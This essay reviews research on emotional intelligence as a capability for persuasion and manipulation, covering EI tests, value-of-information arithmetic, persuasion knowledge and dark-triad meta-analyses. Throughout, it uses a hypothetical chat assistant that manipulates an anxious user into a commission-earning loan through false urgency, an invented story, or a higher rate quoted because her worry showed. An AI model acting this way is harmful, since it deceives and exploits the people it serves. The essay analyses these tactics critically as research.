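# Emotional intelligence of AI systems as a capability for persuasion and manipulation

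## What do emotional intelligence, persuasion and manipulation mean here?

Emotional intelligence (EI) is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, both one's own and other people's. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed the concept in 1990 as a skill that varies from person to person, much as verbal ability does. Researchers have since begun to study the same skill in AI systems, especially the chat assistants that many people now turn to with their worries. A system that reads feelings accurately may be better at influencing its users, including against their interests.

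Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a letter to her landlord and mentions that she is anxious about money. The assistant can help her list what she owes and when, and point out that nothing large is due for six weeks. Or, if the company that runs it earns a commission on loans, it can tell her how relieved other borrowers felt after consolidating their debts, and add that the loan offer ends tonight. Both replies are based on the same correct inference about her emotional state. Calling one kind and the other manipulative requires several terms that psychologists and philosophers use in more than one sense.

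### The four abilities

Most work on EI as a mental ability follows Mayer and Salovey's 1997 model, which divides it into perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional Intelligence*, illustrate these with a young man who visits a friend lying unconscious in hospital after a car accident. He perceives emotions when he notices the worry in the relatives' faces and his own guilty relief at being unhurt. He uses emotions when the anxiety in the room draws his attention away from himself and moves him to talk to the family. He understands emotions when he works out that the family's shock mixes surprise with sadness, and asks himself how it will change over time. He manages emotions when he steadies himself, then asks the parents how they are holding up and what he can do.

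Three of these apply to the assistant fairly easily. It perceives anxiety in the user's wording, understands that worry about money tends to grow as a bill comes closer, and manages the worry by choosing a reply that lowers or raises it. The other, using emotions to think, fits a program badly because Mayer and Salovey were describing a reasoner with its own moods, who might save detailed work for when they feel sad. It is also the weakest part of the model for people. In *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016) concede that test results don't show it to be a separate mental ability, though they keep it as part of the subject matter.

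The three psychologists have changed how they describe managing emotions. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) restates the 1997 version as regulating emotions for the well-being of oneself and others. The 2016 list instead includes managing other people's emotions "to achieve a desired outcome", without specifying who desires it. A salesman who gets a signature by working a customer into a mild panic has managed emotions well by the 2016 wording and badly by the 1997 version. In the 2016 article, the psychologists also separate skill from conduct, because what a person does with an intelligence also depends on motives, social style and self-control. The 2016 wording is therefore probably the better description of an ability, though it is less reassuring.

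### Tests against questionnaires

Mayer and his colleagues measure EI the way others measure intelligence, by setting problems and marking the answers. EI in this sense is called ability EI, and their test for it is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). In one sample item, test-takers choose which feeling would most likely turn into anger if it grew stronger and were combined with a sense of injustice. The options are frustration (the correct answer), guilt, melancholy and fatigue.

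Researchers measure trait EI with questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Respondents answer true or false to statements such as "I understand my emotions well".

The questionnaire is a poor substitute for the test, because the two sets of scores barely correlate. In the genetics paper *Emotional Intelligence in Carriers of Different СОМТ, BDNF, DRD2 and HTR2A Genotypes*, the same people took three EI measures. The two self-report scales correlated at .44 with each other but at only .09 and .08 with the MSCEIT, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Brackett and Mayer (2003), in *Convergent, discriminant, and incremental validity of competing measures of emotional intelligence*, had already found a similar pattern with the MSCEIT and two other questionnaires.

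Part of the explanation is that people judge their own skill poorly. Someone who misreads faces may never be told, and he rates himself based on general confidence, his mood that day and wishful thinking. The rest is that the questionnaires also measure personality. In correlations that Mayer and colleagues collected in 2008, one widely used questionnaire, the TEIQue, correlated at −.70 with neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood. Two questionnaires designed to measure neuroticism correlate with each other about as strongly (.66). The MSCEIT's correlation with neuroticism was −.08. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 142 data sources by van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), also found that a general factor extracted from personality scores correlated at about .85 with trait EI and .28 with ability EI.

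The two measures also differ in that a test measures a person's best performance on a problem, while a questionnaire measures what they usually do. *Integrating emotion regulation and emotional intelligence traditions*, a meta-analysis that tries to reconcile the camps, describes a model with three levels: whether a person knows how to do something, whether they can do it when the moment comes, and whether they typically do it. For example, many people know that they should not shout when angry but still do.

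The ability tests still have problems. *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence* (O'Connor, Hill and colleagues, 2019) advises non-experts with no particular preference to start with a questionnaire, because questionnaires are more reliable and predict everyday behaviour better. It also reports that many theorists suspect ability EI is just ordinary intelligence, though the MSCEIT's developers, who receive royalties from the test, disagree. The answer key is another problem because, unlike a sum, an item about guilt and melancholy has no right answer beyond the one a panel of emotion researchers gives. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) found that for most items, the people most likely to choose the "most correct" option were not the most able. For the 2025 revision, eight psychologists worked from manuals of published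 research, debated the answers and dropped items on which they could not agree. This is an improvement, but the key still rests on agreement among experts.

The anxious user needs emotion reading, that is, for the assistant to infer what she in particular feels. Someone can do well on general questions about emotion and still misjudge the person in front of them. Mayer and colleagues once tried scoring answers against the reported feelings of a real target person, but dropped the method, partly because some targets react in odd ways. MSCEIT scores also correlate only loosely with other tests of recognising emotion. The 2008 article puts most of these correlations between .00 and .30, although *TIE*, a paper on a rival ability test, cites one of .56 with a test that uses photographs of eyes. Language models now take tests of this kind too, and their scores may not show how well they read a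 particular person either.

The kind of EI a study measured matters because most studies use questionnaires rather than ability tests. Davis and Nichols (2016), in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, list sixteen studies that link high EI to undesirable interpersonal effects, such as emotional manipulation and delinquency. Only five of the sixteen used an ability test. The other eleven largely measured how good people believe they are with emotions.

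### Machiavellianism and the dark triad

Machiavellianism is a personality trait marked by cynicism, self-interest and readiness to manipulate. It is usually measured with the Mach-IV, a questionnaire of twenty statements. A typical statement is that the best way to handle people is to tell them what they want to hear. Nine of the statements concern deceit in dealings with others, nine a cynical view of human nature and two a lack of morality (Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues, 2013, *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*). Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 20 to 140. The total measures the degree of the trait and does not sort people into Machiavellians and non-Machiavellians. The 107 French volunteers in that study averaged about 72.

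Psychologists often study the trait together with narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness, with little remorse), and call the three the dark triad. All three involve callous and manipulative behaviour.

The Mach-IV is a self-report scale, like the trait EI questionnaires. People who score high on it endorse manipulation as a way to get ahead, but they may or may not be good at it. Al Aïn and colleagues call what the scale assesses "Machiavellian Intelligence", which is an unfortunate name because the scale doesn't test whether respondents can deceive anyone. In the loan example, Machiavellianism concerns wanting to sell to the anxious user at her expense, which is separate from noticing that she is anxious.

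### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and exploitation

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication, without force. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), who ran Google DeepMind's experiments on the subject, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim, and succeeds only if the reasons survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat deception, which is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which forcibly removes options, and from nudging, which rearranges them (by setting a healthier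 default on a menu, for example).

They then distinguish two ways in which manipulation can harm. Process harm is the bypassing itself, which interferes with the person's capacity to decide for herself. On their definition, every act of manipulation does this. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt works and the changed belief or behaviour is bad for the person.

Suppose the assistant invents a former customer who ignored her debts and lost her home, and the story shakes the user so much that she finally draws up a budget. This is process harm alone, because the assistant deceived her but she is better off. A user can also be worse off without being manipulated. If the assistant gives her honest, well-reasoned advice about her savings and the market then falls, she loses money even though the assistant didn't bypass her reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately don't address when rational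 persuasion does harm.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues want to count process harm as well, partly because before a company releases a model, it can observe what the model writes but not yet how the writing affects readers.

Exploitation means using knowledge of a person's state to get an outcome that is against her interests. It overlaps with manipulation, but either can occur without the other. The budget story was manipulation but not exploitation, because it served her. If the assistant presses a real deadline when she is too worried to compare rates, the loan offer can be exploitation even if every sentence in it is true. An assistant could also infer from her worry that she would accept a higher rate, and simply quote her that rate.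 She would pay more because her worry showed, but a check that looks only for manipulative language would miss this, because the assistant told no lie and put no pressure on her judgement.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and appeals to emotion are the hard case. If it includes every influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, then a gentle tone that calms the user is manipulation, and so is most comfort. On Robert Noggle's narrower view, manipulation leaves the person in a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The gentle tone isn't manipulation on this view, because nothing large is due for six weeks and less fear suits her situation better. The talk of tonight's deadline is manipulation if it leaves her more afraid of waiting than she has reason to be. The psychology of EI gives Noggle's view some support. Mayer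 and colleagues treat emotions as signals that carry information, with fear a signal of threat, and on that account someone who makes a real danger vivid gives the listener something to reason with. Akbulut and colleagues combine the two criteria in their definition, in which undermining a person's deliberation induces Noggle's faulty state. The two criteria often lead to different verdicts on an assistant with a warm manner, and Noggle's seems more useful, since the other would count ordinary kindness as manipulation.

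When the assistant answers the anxious user, its ability to read her feelings, the goal its reply serves and the reply's effect on her are three separate things. The goal may come from the company's instructions, her own request or whatever the model's training happened to reward. The effect is the hardest to study, because researchers cannot ethically ruin anyone's finances to test a technique, so they measure changed opinions and small choices instead. Researchers can infer little about one of the three from evidence about another. An assistant may read her feelings perfectly when its goal is only to help with the letter, and one built to sell loans may misjudge her mood so badly that she closes the window.

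## Why would reading feelings help someone influence another person?

Reading a person's feelings helps an influencer choose what to say to them. A salesman who can tell that a customer is anxious can choose words that suit her mood, while one who can't has to use whatever works on most customers. How much this helps depends on how accurate the reading is, which messages the influencer has available, and how differently people respond to them.

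### The steps of emotional influence

Influencing someone through their emotions takes roughly five steps: notice what they feel, infer what they fear or want, choose a message, deliver it, then watch their reaction and adjust. Reading feelings covers the first step, much of the second, and watching the reaction in the last. The attempt can fail at any step, even if the others go well.

The user's anxiety was easy to notice in the loan example because she typed that she was anxious about money. Many people never mention their feelings, and a system that receives only text can't see their faces or hear their voices. It can also find a feeling that isn't there, for instance by mistaking a hurried writer's curt message for anger. A person trying to influence others also has limited attention. *Strategic use of emotional intelligence in organizational settings* (2010), a paper on self-serving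 uses of EI, suggests that emotionally skilled people gain at work by focusing on the feelings of those who matter most to them. An assistant can analyse every user's messages, so it doesn't need to pick its targets this way.

After detecting that the user is anxious, an assistant still has to identify what she is anxious about. She may fear eviction, fear looking like a bad tenant, or just want to be done with the letter. If the assistant gets this wrong, it will talk about her bills when she is worried about her landlord's opinion. This step is probably the hardest, because the same few words fit several different fears.

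The influencer also needs to know how people in that state respond in order to choose a message. Someone who reads fear perfectly but believes that frightened people always act fast will pick the wrong words for those who freeze. Reading a caller's feelings doesn't help a call-centre worker who has to follow a fixed script, because he can't change what he says.

Displaying emotion convincingly is a separate skill from reading it. Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014) retells a case from Gideon Kunda's study of a computer company, in which a manager told a colleague "how excited we all are" about his project while backing away from it so that the colleague would take the blame when it failed. The trick depended more on faking excitement and hiding the manager's real opinion than on reading the colleague's feelings. An assistant that writes text has no facial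 expressions to control, but stock sympathy can still sound insincere.

The 2010 paper also lists misattribution, in which the influencer gets someone to attribute a feeling to the wrong cause. For example, the assistant might bring up the loan just after a soothing exchange so that the user connects her relief with the loan.

Finally, the influencer has to interpret the reaction. A chat assistant usually sees only what the user types next, and "OK, thanks" could come from someone it has persuaded or from someone who has had enough. A user who closes the window gives no reason. But when the user does reply, the assistant can correct earlier mistakes. If the user says that money isn't the problem, the assistant can drop the subject and ask what is. Its first reading of the user can therefore be less accurate in a long conversation than when it sends only a single message.

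### What a reading is worth

Economists measure the usefulness of a piece of information by what it adds to a decision. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the value of a signal as the best expected payoff with the signal minus the best expected payoff without it. A signal here is any observation that carries information about a hidden fact, such as a tense phrase in a message. If the payoff is the chance that a message succeeds, then:

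*value of reading = expected success when the influencer chooses the message after seeing the person's state − expected success of the best single message for everyone*

As an invented example, suppose 30% of people are anxious and 70% are calm, and the influencer can send either a reassuring message or an urgent one.

| Message | Succeeds with the anxious | Succeeds with the calm | Succeeds overall |
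|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Urgency | 10% | 30% | 24% |

Reassurance has an overall success rate of 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.29, so an influencer who can't read anyone's feelings should reassure everyone and succeed 29% of the time. One who reads feelings perfectly would reassure the anxious people and hurry the calm ones, which raises the success rate by 7 percentage points, to 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.36.

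Now suppose the influencer correctly reads 80% of anxious people and 80% of calm people. The success rate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42 with the anxious and 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28 with the calm. The overall rate is 32.2%, a gain of 3.2 points, which is less than half the gain from perfect reading. Most of the loss comes from hurrying anxious people who were misread as calm, which lowers the chance of success with each of them from 50% to 10%.

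An influencer who follows a reading with accuracy q succeeds with probability 0.17 + 0.19q. This exceeds the 29% success rate from reassuring everyone only when q is above about 63%. At 60% accuracy, following the reading succeeds only 28.4% of the time. A sensible influencer would ignore such a reading, so its value is zero rather than negative. In the textbook's simpler example, the two states are equally common and the two mistakes equally bad, so any accuracy above 50% has some value.

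An overall accuracy score can also mislead. A program that labels everyone calm would be right about 70% of these people but useless to the influencer. Accuracy also matters less when a feeling is rare, because more of the people labeled with it don't have it. Even with the 80% reading, only 63% of the people labeled anxious are anxious, because calm people outnumber them and some are mislabeled. The textbook's example is a medical test that detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, for a condition that 1% of people have. Someone who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than ill. If 1% of users were in despair and an assistant detected it with the same error rates, about five in six of its alarms would be false.

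More evidence about the person doesn't always help either. One of the textbook's exercises compares a single 75% accurate signal with two independent ones, again with equally common states and equally bad mistakes. The second signal doesn't improve the decision. When the two agree, the decision-maker does what the first alone would have suggested, and when they disagree, both states are equally likely, so following the first is as good as any other choice. By the same logic, adding voice to text could make an assistant better at recognising feelings without making it more persuasive.

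The value of reading feelings also depends on what other messages are available. If the invented example included a third message, perhaps a plain and well-argued one, that succeeded with 40% of each group, the influencer could send it to everyone and succeed 40% of the time without any reading. At 80% accuracy, reassuring the people read as anxious would succeed only about 39% of the time, because over a third of them are calm. The influencer would do better to send everyone the plain message, so reading would add nothing. Above about 82% accuracy, reading would help again, because reassurance still works best on people who really are anxious, but even perfect reading would raise the success rate only from 40% to 43%.

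Making several attempts can also replace reading feelings. If the influencer could send both of the original messages in turn, and a failed first message didn't make the second less effective, about 47% of people would accept one or the other. Reading their feelings wouldn't change that figure, because the order of the messages wouldn't matter. In practice a clumsy message often does make the next one less effective, but the chance to try again is still a reason to expect reading feelings to matter more in a single advertisement than in a long chat.

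Reading emotions should help an influencer most when people in different moods need different messages, no single message works well for everyone, and there are few chances to try again. Researchers can test whether language models are in that position by telling a model a person's emotional state in some trials and withholding it in others.

### Why better information serves any goal

This arithmetic holds whatever counts as success, whether the anxious user signs for a loan or draws up a budget. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result of this kind in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Blackwell's informativeness theorem shows that a more informative signal is at least as good for every decision-maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs.

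Here, one signal is "more informative" than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, flipping one in six answers at random turns an 80% accurate reading into a 70% accurate one. Anyone with the 80% version could add this noise themselves and act as they would have with the 70% version, so having the better one can't leave them worse off. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if no amount of added noise turns signal A into signal B, then B is more useful than A for some decision.

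*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result using loss functions, which are rules for scoring how bad each outcome is. For any loss function, a decision-maker who updates beliefs by the laws of probability will find a more informative signal at least as good as a less informative one. A helper and an exploiter who talk to the same user may differ only in their loss functions, so a more informative reading of her feelings is at least as good for both of them.

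The theorem shows only that the more accurate signal is "at least as good" for both, so the improvement could be worth a lot to one and nothing to the other. The theorem also can't rank every pair of signals. A helper may most want to know whether a user is in crisis, while a loan seller may most want to know how quickly she tires of comparing offers. If one system detected only crises and another only impatience, neither signal would be a noisy version of the other, and the helper and the seller might each prefer a different system. A developer could in principle protect users by choosing which feelings a product detects, but not by making the same detection more accurate. However, a general-purpose language model probably couldn't learn to recognise crises from text without also learning to recognise impatience.

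### When people know about the reading

Blackwell's theorem applies to one decision-maker facing facts that don't react, such as the weather. People may behave differently once they learn that a system is reading their feelings, and in that case extra information can hurt whoever has it.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses two manufacturers of the same good to show how extra information can hurt the player who has it. If neither firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, they earn the same profit. If one firm sees the other's output before deciding, and both know this, the firm that moves first can commit to a high output, and its rival does best by cutting back. The rival earns less than before because it has more information and can't credibly ignore it. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect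 information* (2020) includes a game in which cheaper information lowers the informed player's payoff, because the opponent plays it safe more often to avoid being exploited.

The anxious user could protect herself by never mentioning money, closing the window, or pretending to be calm. The textbook's version of Bengt Holmström's model of careers, in which employees work harder to look talented, suggests that pretending becomes more worthwhile as the assistant gets better at reading feelings, because a precise signal is more worth influencing than a noisy one. In the model, the manager expects the extra effort and corrects for it, so the employees still make the effort but gain no unearned reputation. Concealment would also hinder an honest assistant, because it would no longer learn what its users were worried about.

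In the invented example with two messages, a fairly small reaction to knowing that one's feelings are being read would cancel the benefit. If people became a fifth less likely to respond to any message, perfect reading would do slightly worse than no reading. With 80% accurate reading, a drop of a tenth would be enough.

The main theory of how people respond to attempts to influence them comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems describe the parts of Friestad and Wright's model in *The Washing Knowledge Model*. An agent tries to persuade a target, and both draw on what they know about the topic, about persuasion and about each other. The target's response, called coping, doesn't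 have to be resistance. A customer who recognises a sales pitch may still listen because she wants to buy something and the salesman knows the product. Reading emotions adds to what the agent knows about the target, and the target's knowledge of persuasion can offset this advantage.

Research on the model mostly supports the idea that recognising a persuasion attempt makes people warier. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that most studies found more coping and less favourable views of the marketer's actions, though results vary considerably. In a meta-analysis of 61 papers, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues found that disclosing sponsored content increased resistance and made the content less credible. These studies concern marketing, and labelling an article as an advertisement differs from telling readers that an assistant is tracking their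 mood. The studies make a backlash plausible but don't estimate its size.

People also don't always use this knowledge. Nielsen and colleagues cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that customers were less likely to apply it when the seller's motives were hidden and the situation was mentally demanding. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who concentrate on avoiding losses with people who concentrate on gains, and concluded that this focus affects how alert they are to persuasion. The difference in alertness disappeared when the manipulative intent was obvious or when the researchers primed people to be suspicious. Someone anxious about money might watch for losses, and so for tricks, but her worry could also take up the attention she needs to spot them.

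Friestad and Wright's original model applies only when the target recognises the persuasion attempt. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Isaac and Calder's *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025) extends the model to hidden attempts, where people may still respond based on their general beliefs about the medium. For example, a user who distrusts all chatbots might be cautious even without noticing a specific attempt. But if an assistant infers that she is anxious and quotes her a higher loan rate, she can't recognise what happened unless she also sees the rate it quotes to calmer people.

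## Are emotionally intelligent people more Machiavellian?

People can use an accurate reading of others' feelings to exploit them as well as to help them. On average, though, people with high EI score slightly lower on Machiavellianism than others, whether researchers measure EI with a test or a questionnaire. The link is weak, and it reflects people's willingness to admit to manipulation more than their ability to manipulate.

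### The emotional manipulation scale

Much of the later work builds on *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007). The first sample was 199 British students, average age 21, who took an EI test (the MSCEIT) and a self-report EI questionnaire. The second was 341 adults, average age 40, who filled in a short version of the TEIQue. Machiavellianism correlated negatively with both tested and self-reported EI, and also with agreeableness and conscientiousness. According to Davis and Nichols, people high in Machiavellianism reported on the questionnaire that they had most trouble handling other people's emotions, while on the test they had trouble identifying and understanding their own.

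Austin and colleagues suspected that existing EI measures missed a talent for emotional manipulation, so they wrote a questionnaire to measure it, with items drawn from discussion groups of psychology undergraduates. People who scored high on it also tended to score high on Machiavellianism, but their EI was no higher or lower than other people's.

When correlations are weak, Machiavellianism can be negatively related to EI and positively related to emotional manipulation without manipulators having low EI. Suppose Machiavellianism correlates at −.3 with EI and at +.5 with emotional manipulation (invented figures). The correlation between EI and manipulation could then be anything from about −.98 to +.68, so a result near zero is unsurprising.

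The manipulation scale and the Mach-IV both measure willingness to manipulate rather than success at it, so it is unsurprising that they agree. Austin and colleagues likewise concluded that people high in Machiavellianism endorse emotional manipulation, but that, given their lower EI, whether they succeed at it "remains to be established".

One weakness of the 2007 scale was that it drew on undergraduates, who may not think of tactics that other people use. Austin and O'Donnell developed a successor in *Development and preliminary validation of a scale to assess managing the emotions* (2013). They asked 206 people to describe real attempts to change someone's mood. These included attempts made on the participants and attempts they had witnessed, as well as their own, because few people volunteer their own nastiest behaviour. The researchers turned the incidents into questionnaire items, added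 items from the 2007 scale and gave the questionnaire to 695 people.

Two of the habits that emerged were manipulative. One was making others feel worse, for example by undermining their confidence. The other was putting on a show for selfish reasons, such as flattery, sulking or making someone feel guilty. Both were more common among people high in any of the three dark traits and less common among people high in trait EI, who more often reported comforting others or cheering them up. But the helpful and manipulative habits were only weakly related, so someone who often comforts people is only slightly less likely than average to flatter them for gain.

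### What the meta-analyses found

*The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis that pooled 38 studies and analyzed the two kinds of EI and the three dark traits separately. Its correlations are corrected for measurement error, so they estimate what perfectly reliable measures would show and are somewhat larger than the raw correlations.

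| Dark trait | Samples | People | Correlation with ability EI | Correlation with trait EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 13 | 4,748 | −.31 | −.27 |
| Psychopathy | 25 | 5,725 | −.21 | −.16 |
| Narcissism | 14 | 5,297 | −.10 | .05 |

Machiavellianism and psychopathy were each significantly associated with both ability and trait EI, but narcissism was not associated significantly with either (based on 95% confidence intervals). The associations did not differ significantly between ability and trait EI, which is a little surprising because the two barely correlate with each other.

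Ability EI and Machiavellianism have about 10% of their variation in common (the square of their correlation, 0.31 × 0.31). A straight-line relationship with EI therefore leaves about 90% of the differences between people in Machiavellianism unexplained. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of the people in the top half for ability EI are also in the top half for Machiavellianism, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The overlap falls further below chance at the extremes, where about 3% of the people in the top tenth for EI would also be in the top tenth for Machiavellianism, rather than 10%.

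Miao and colleagues suggest that employers could use EI scales to screen out candidates high in Machiavellianism and psychopathy. This seems optimistic, because an employer who hired only from the top half for EI would still hire many Machiavellians.

Michels's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit*, includes a larger meta-analysis, written with Ralf Schulze, of 109 correlations from 71 studies. It reports six average correlations, one for each dark trait with each kind of EI, based on between 1,561 and 8,127 people each. Five are between −.23 and −.13, without correction for measurement error, and the sixth, between narcissism and trait EI, is +.15. All six differ significantly from zero.

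A third meta-analysis, *Emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism* (Tsirimokou, Richardson and Palaskas, 2021), covered only Machiavellianism and found an average of −.25 across 29 studies in 17 papers. It counts the 199 students from the 2007 study twice, once for each EI measure, so there are fewer than 29 separate groups. The three meta-analyses also overlap. Michels, for instance, searched Miao and colleagues' references for studies to include. The agreement among the three shows that the average doesn't depend much on who pools the studies, but it doesn't count as three independent confirmations.

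The results behind these averages also vary widely. In Miao and colleagues' data, sampling error and similar statistical noise explained only 31% of the variation among the Machiavellianism results. The choice of questionnaire explained some of the rest. The correlation was −.37 in studies that used the Mach-IV and −.22 in those that used the Dirty Dozen, a short questionnaire with four items for each dark trait. Walker, Double and Birney (2021), in *The Complicated Relationship Between the Dark Triad and Emotional Intelligence*, also attribute the field's inconsistent findings partly to its many measures.

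### Narcissism differs from the other two traits

Michels recommends that researchers stop studying the dark triad as a unit and drop the term. The EI results are a good argument for this, because narcissism relates to EI differently than the other two traits do.

Narcissists rate their own emotional skills highly, but their test scores don't support this. Michels attributes the gap to their well-known tendency to overrate themselves. *Narcissists report high emotional intelligence but perform worse on objective tests* (Hedrih, 2025), a PsyPost report on a Spanish survey, describes the same pattern, with narcissism linked to higher self-reported EI but lower EI on an objective test. A study that used only a questionnaire could easily conclude that narcissists have high EI.

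The pooled figures for narcissism are also the least trustworthy. Researchers may leave dull or unwelcome results unpublished, which distorts the published average. Miao and colleagues found almost no sign of this bias for Machiavellianism, but signs of moderate bias for psychopathy and severe bias for narcissism. The missing narcissism results were probably negative, so the true correlation may be lower than the published average. Nguyen, Takahashi and Nham (2022) pooled 32 studies in *Relationship between emotional intelligence and narcissism* and again found that the relationship varied.

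For psychopathy, the average correlation is negative, and *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy* (Gómez-Leal, Megías and colleagues, 2018) also found a negative average in data from 2,401 people. The choice of instrument matters even more here. Miao and colleagues report a correlation of −.43 when studies used the Dirty Dozen, a self-report questionnaire, and −.03 when they used the PCL-R, a checklist that a trained rater completes from an interview and records. Self-report can't fully explain this difference, because the PPI, which is also a self-report inventory, gave a correlation close to zero (.05).

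### Why the correlation is negative

Ordinary personality differences probably explain much of the negative correlation between trait EI and Machiavellianism. Agreeable people describe themselves as good with emotions and reject statements in favour of using others. Michels points out that agreeableness correlates positively with trait EI and strongly negatively with the dark triad. Trait EI and Machiavellianism could therefore be correlated without either affecting the other.

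Another likely cause is that people differ in how much they want to look good. People who care about making a good impression will claim to understand emotions and deny being manipulative, while people who readily admit to lying have less reason to do either. This alone would produce a negative correlation between questionnaires on emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism. Michels suspects that the link with trait EI might shrink a lot, or even vanish, if researchers corrected the scores for this tendency, but nobody had tested the idea.

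Miao and colleagues are less worried about self-report because ability tests of EI, which are hard to fake, gave much the same result. This is a fair point, but the Machiavellianism scores still come from questionnaires, and a person with real emotional skill may quickly notice which answers look bad. If skilled manipulators hide their Machiavellianism better than clumsy ones, the measured correlation will be too negative even with a perfect EI test.

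The result for ability EI is harder to explain, and it surprised Michels. He tentatively suggests that people who like cooperating practise it more, and so learn more of what the tests ask about. Another possible explanation is the test itself. Almost all the studies of ability EI in his meta-analysis used the MSCEIT, whose answer key is based on agreement about the best response. If the key favours considerate ways of managing emotions, someone who knows how to make a colleague panic will get little credit for that skill. The weakest results for both Machiavellianism and psychopathy were in managing emotions, where this would matter most.

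Haag, Poirier and Bellinghausen (2024), in *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad*, gave 231 French managers the Dirty Dozen questionnaire and, instead of the MSCEIT, a 35-item ability test designed for managers. They then used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of scores, to divide the managers into 114 with stronger emotional skills and 117 with weaker ones. The stronger group averaged 11.8 on Machiavellianism and the weaker group 13.8, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A randomly chosen manager from the stronger group would be less Machiavellian than one from the weaker group about 58% of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly in psychopathy or narcissism.

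This is fairly weak evidence that the negative link isn't only a quirk of the MSCEIT. Haag and colleagues compared the groups on three traits, and the one significant difference would be borderline after correcting for the three comparisons. The two groups also differed on only five of the seven skills in the test. They were about equally good at interpreting emotional cues, the skill closest to emotion reading. The less Machiavellian managers were better at predicting how emotions develop and at choosing and regulating them.

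Michels found a similar pattern. Both Machiavellianism and psychopathy had only small negative correlations with perceiving emotions, weaker than their correlations with managing emotions. Few studies report these scores separately, so the comparison is rough. Still, Machiavellians' smallest deficit seems to be in perceiving emotions, the skill that matters most for spotting an anxious person.

Emotional skill and kindness may go together in humans because agreeable people practise their emotional skills when they are kind to others. If so, the link comes from how human personalities develop, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in a language model. An operator can instruct a model to sell loans without making it any worse at recognising worry.

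### Exploitative people who read faces well

Some evidence points the other way. The University of Michigan's *Manipulative and empathetic people both adept at reading emotions* (2013) describes two studies of exploitativeness by the psychologist Sara Konrath and her colleagues. Exploitativeness is the part of narcissism that involves finding it easy to manipulate people.

In the first study, nearly 100 college students looked at 17 pictures of eyes and chose the emotion each expressed. In the second, 88 adults identified the emotions in 20 facial expressions from a different test. In both studies, people who scored higher on exploitativeness were better at recognising negative emotions. They were as good at reading emotions as people who scored high on empathy. Konrath's explanation is that negative emotions often signal vulnerability, so an exploitative person who sees doubt or caution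 in a face may have found someone to exploit.

These studies are more relevant to exploitation than most of the other evidence, because they tested emotion reading directly and found an advantage specifically for feelings that an exploiter could use. But the samples were small. With about 100 people, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±.2, as large as many of the pooled correlations. The exploiters also described themselves as good at manipulation, and the researchers didn't check whether they were.

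The result doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analyses. Exploitativeness is one part of narcissism, and a total narcissism score combines it with other parts, such as wanting to be admired. Similarly, a total EI score combines perceiving emotions with managing them, so someone who is good at spotting fear but poor at calming it could have an average score.

### Willingness and success

Most of this research compares EI with dark personality traits, but some studies compare it directly with self-reported manipulation. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation* (2020) pooled data from 5,687 people. People who rated themselves higher on the abilities in Mayer and Salovey's model tended to score slightly higher on the emotional manipulation scale (a correlation of +.10). People with higher trait EI tended to score slightly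 lower on the 2013 scale's measure of habitually making others feel worse (−.16).

Although the first correlation concerns abilities, people rated their own rather than taking a test. The two results also used different questionnaires for both EI and manipulation, so it isn't clear whether the sign changed because of the kind of EI or the kind of manipulation measured. A person who is confident with emotions might be slightly more willing to steer people and slightly less inclined to upset them. Both effects are tiny, with EI and manipulation sharing 1% of their variation in the first result and under 3% in the second.

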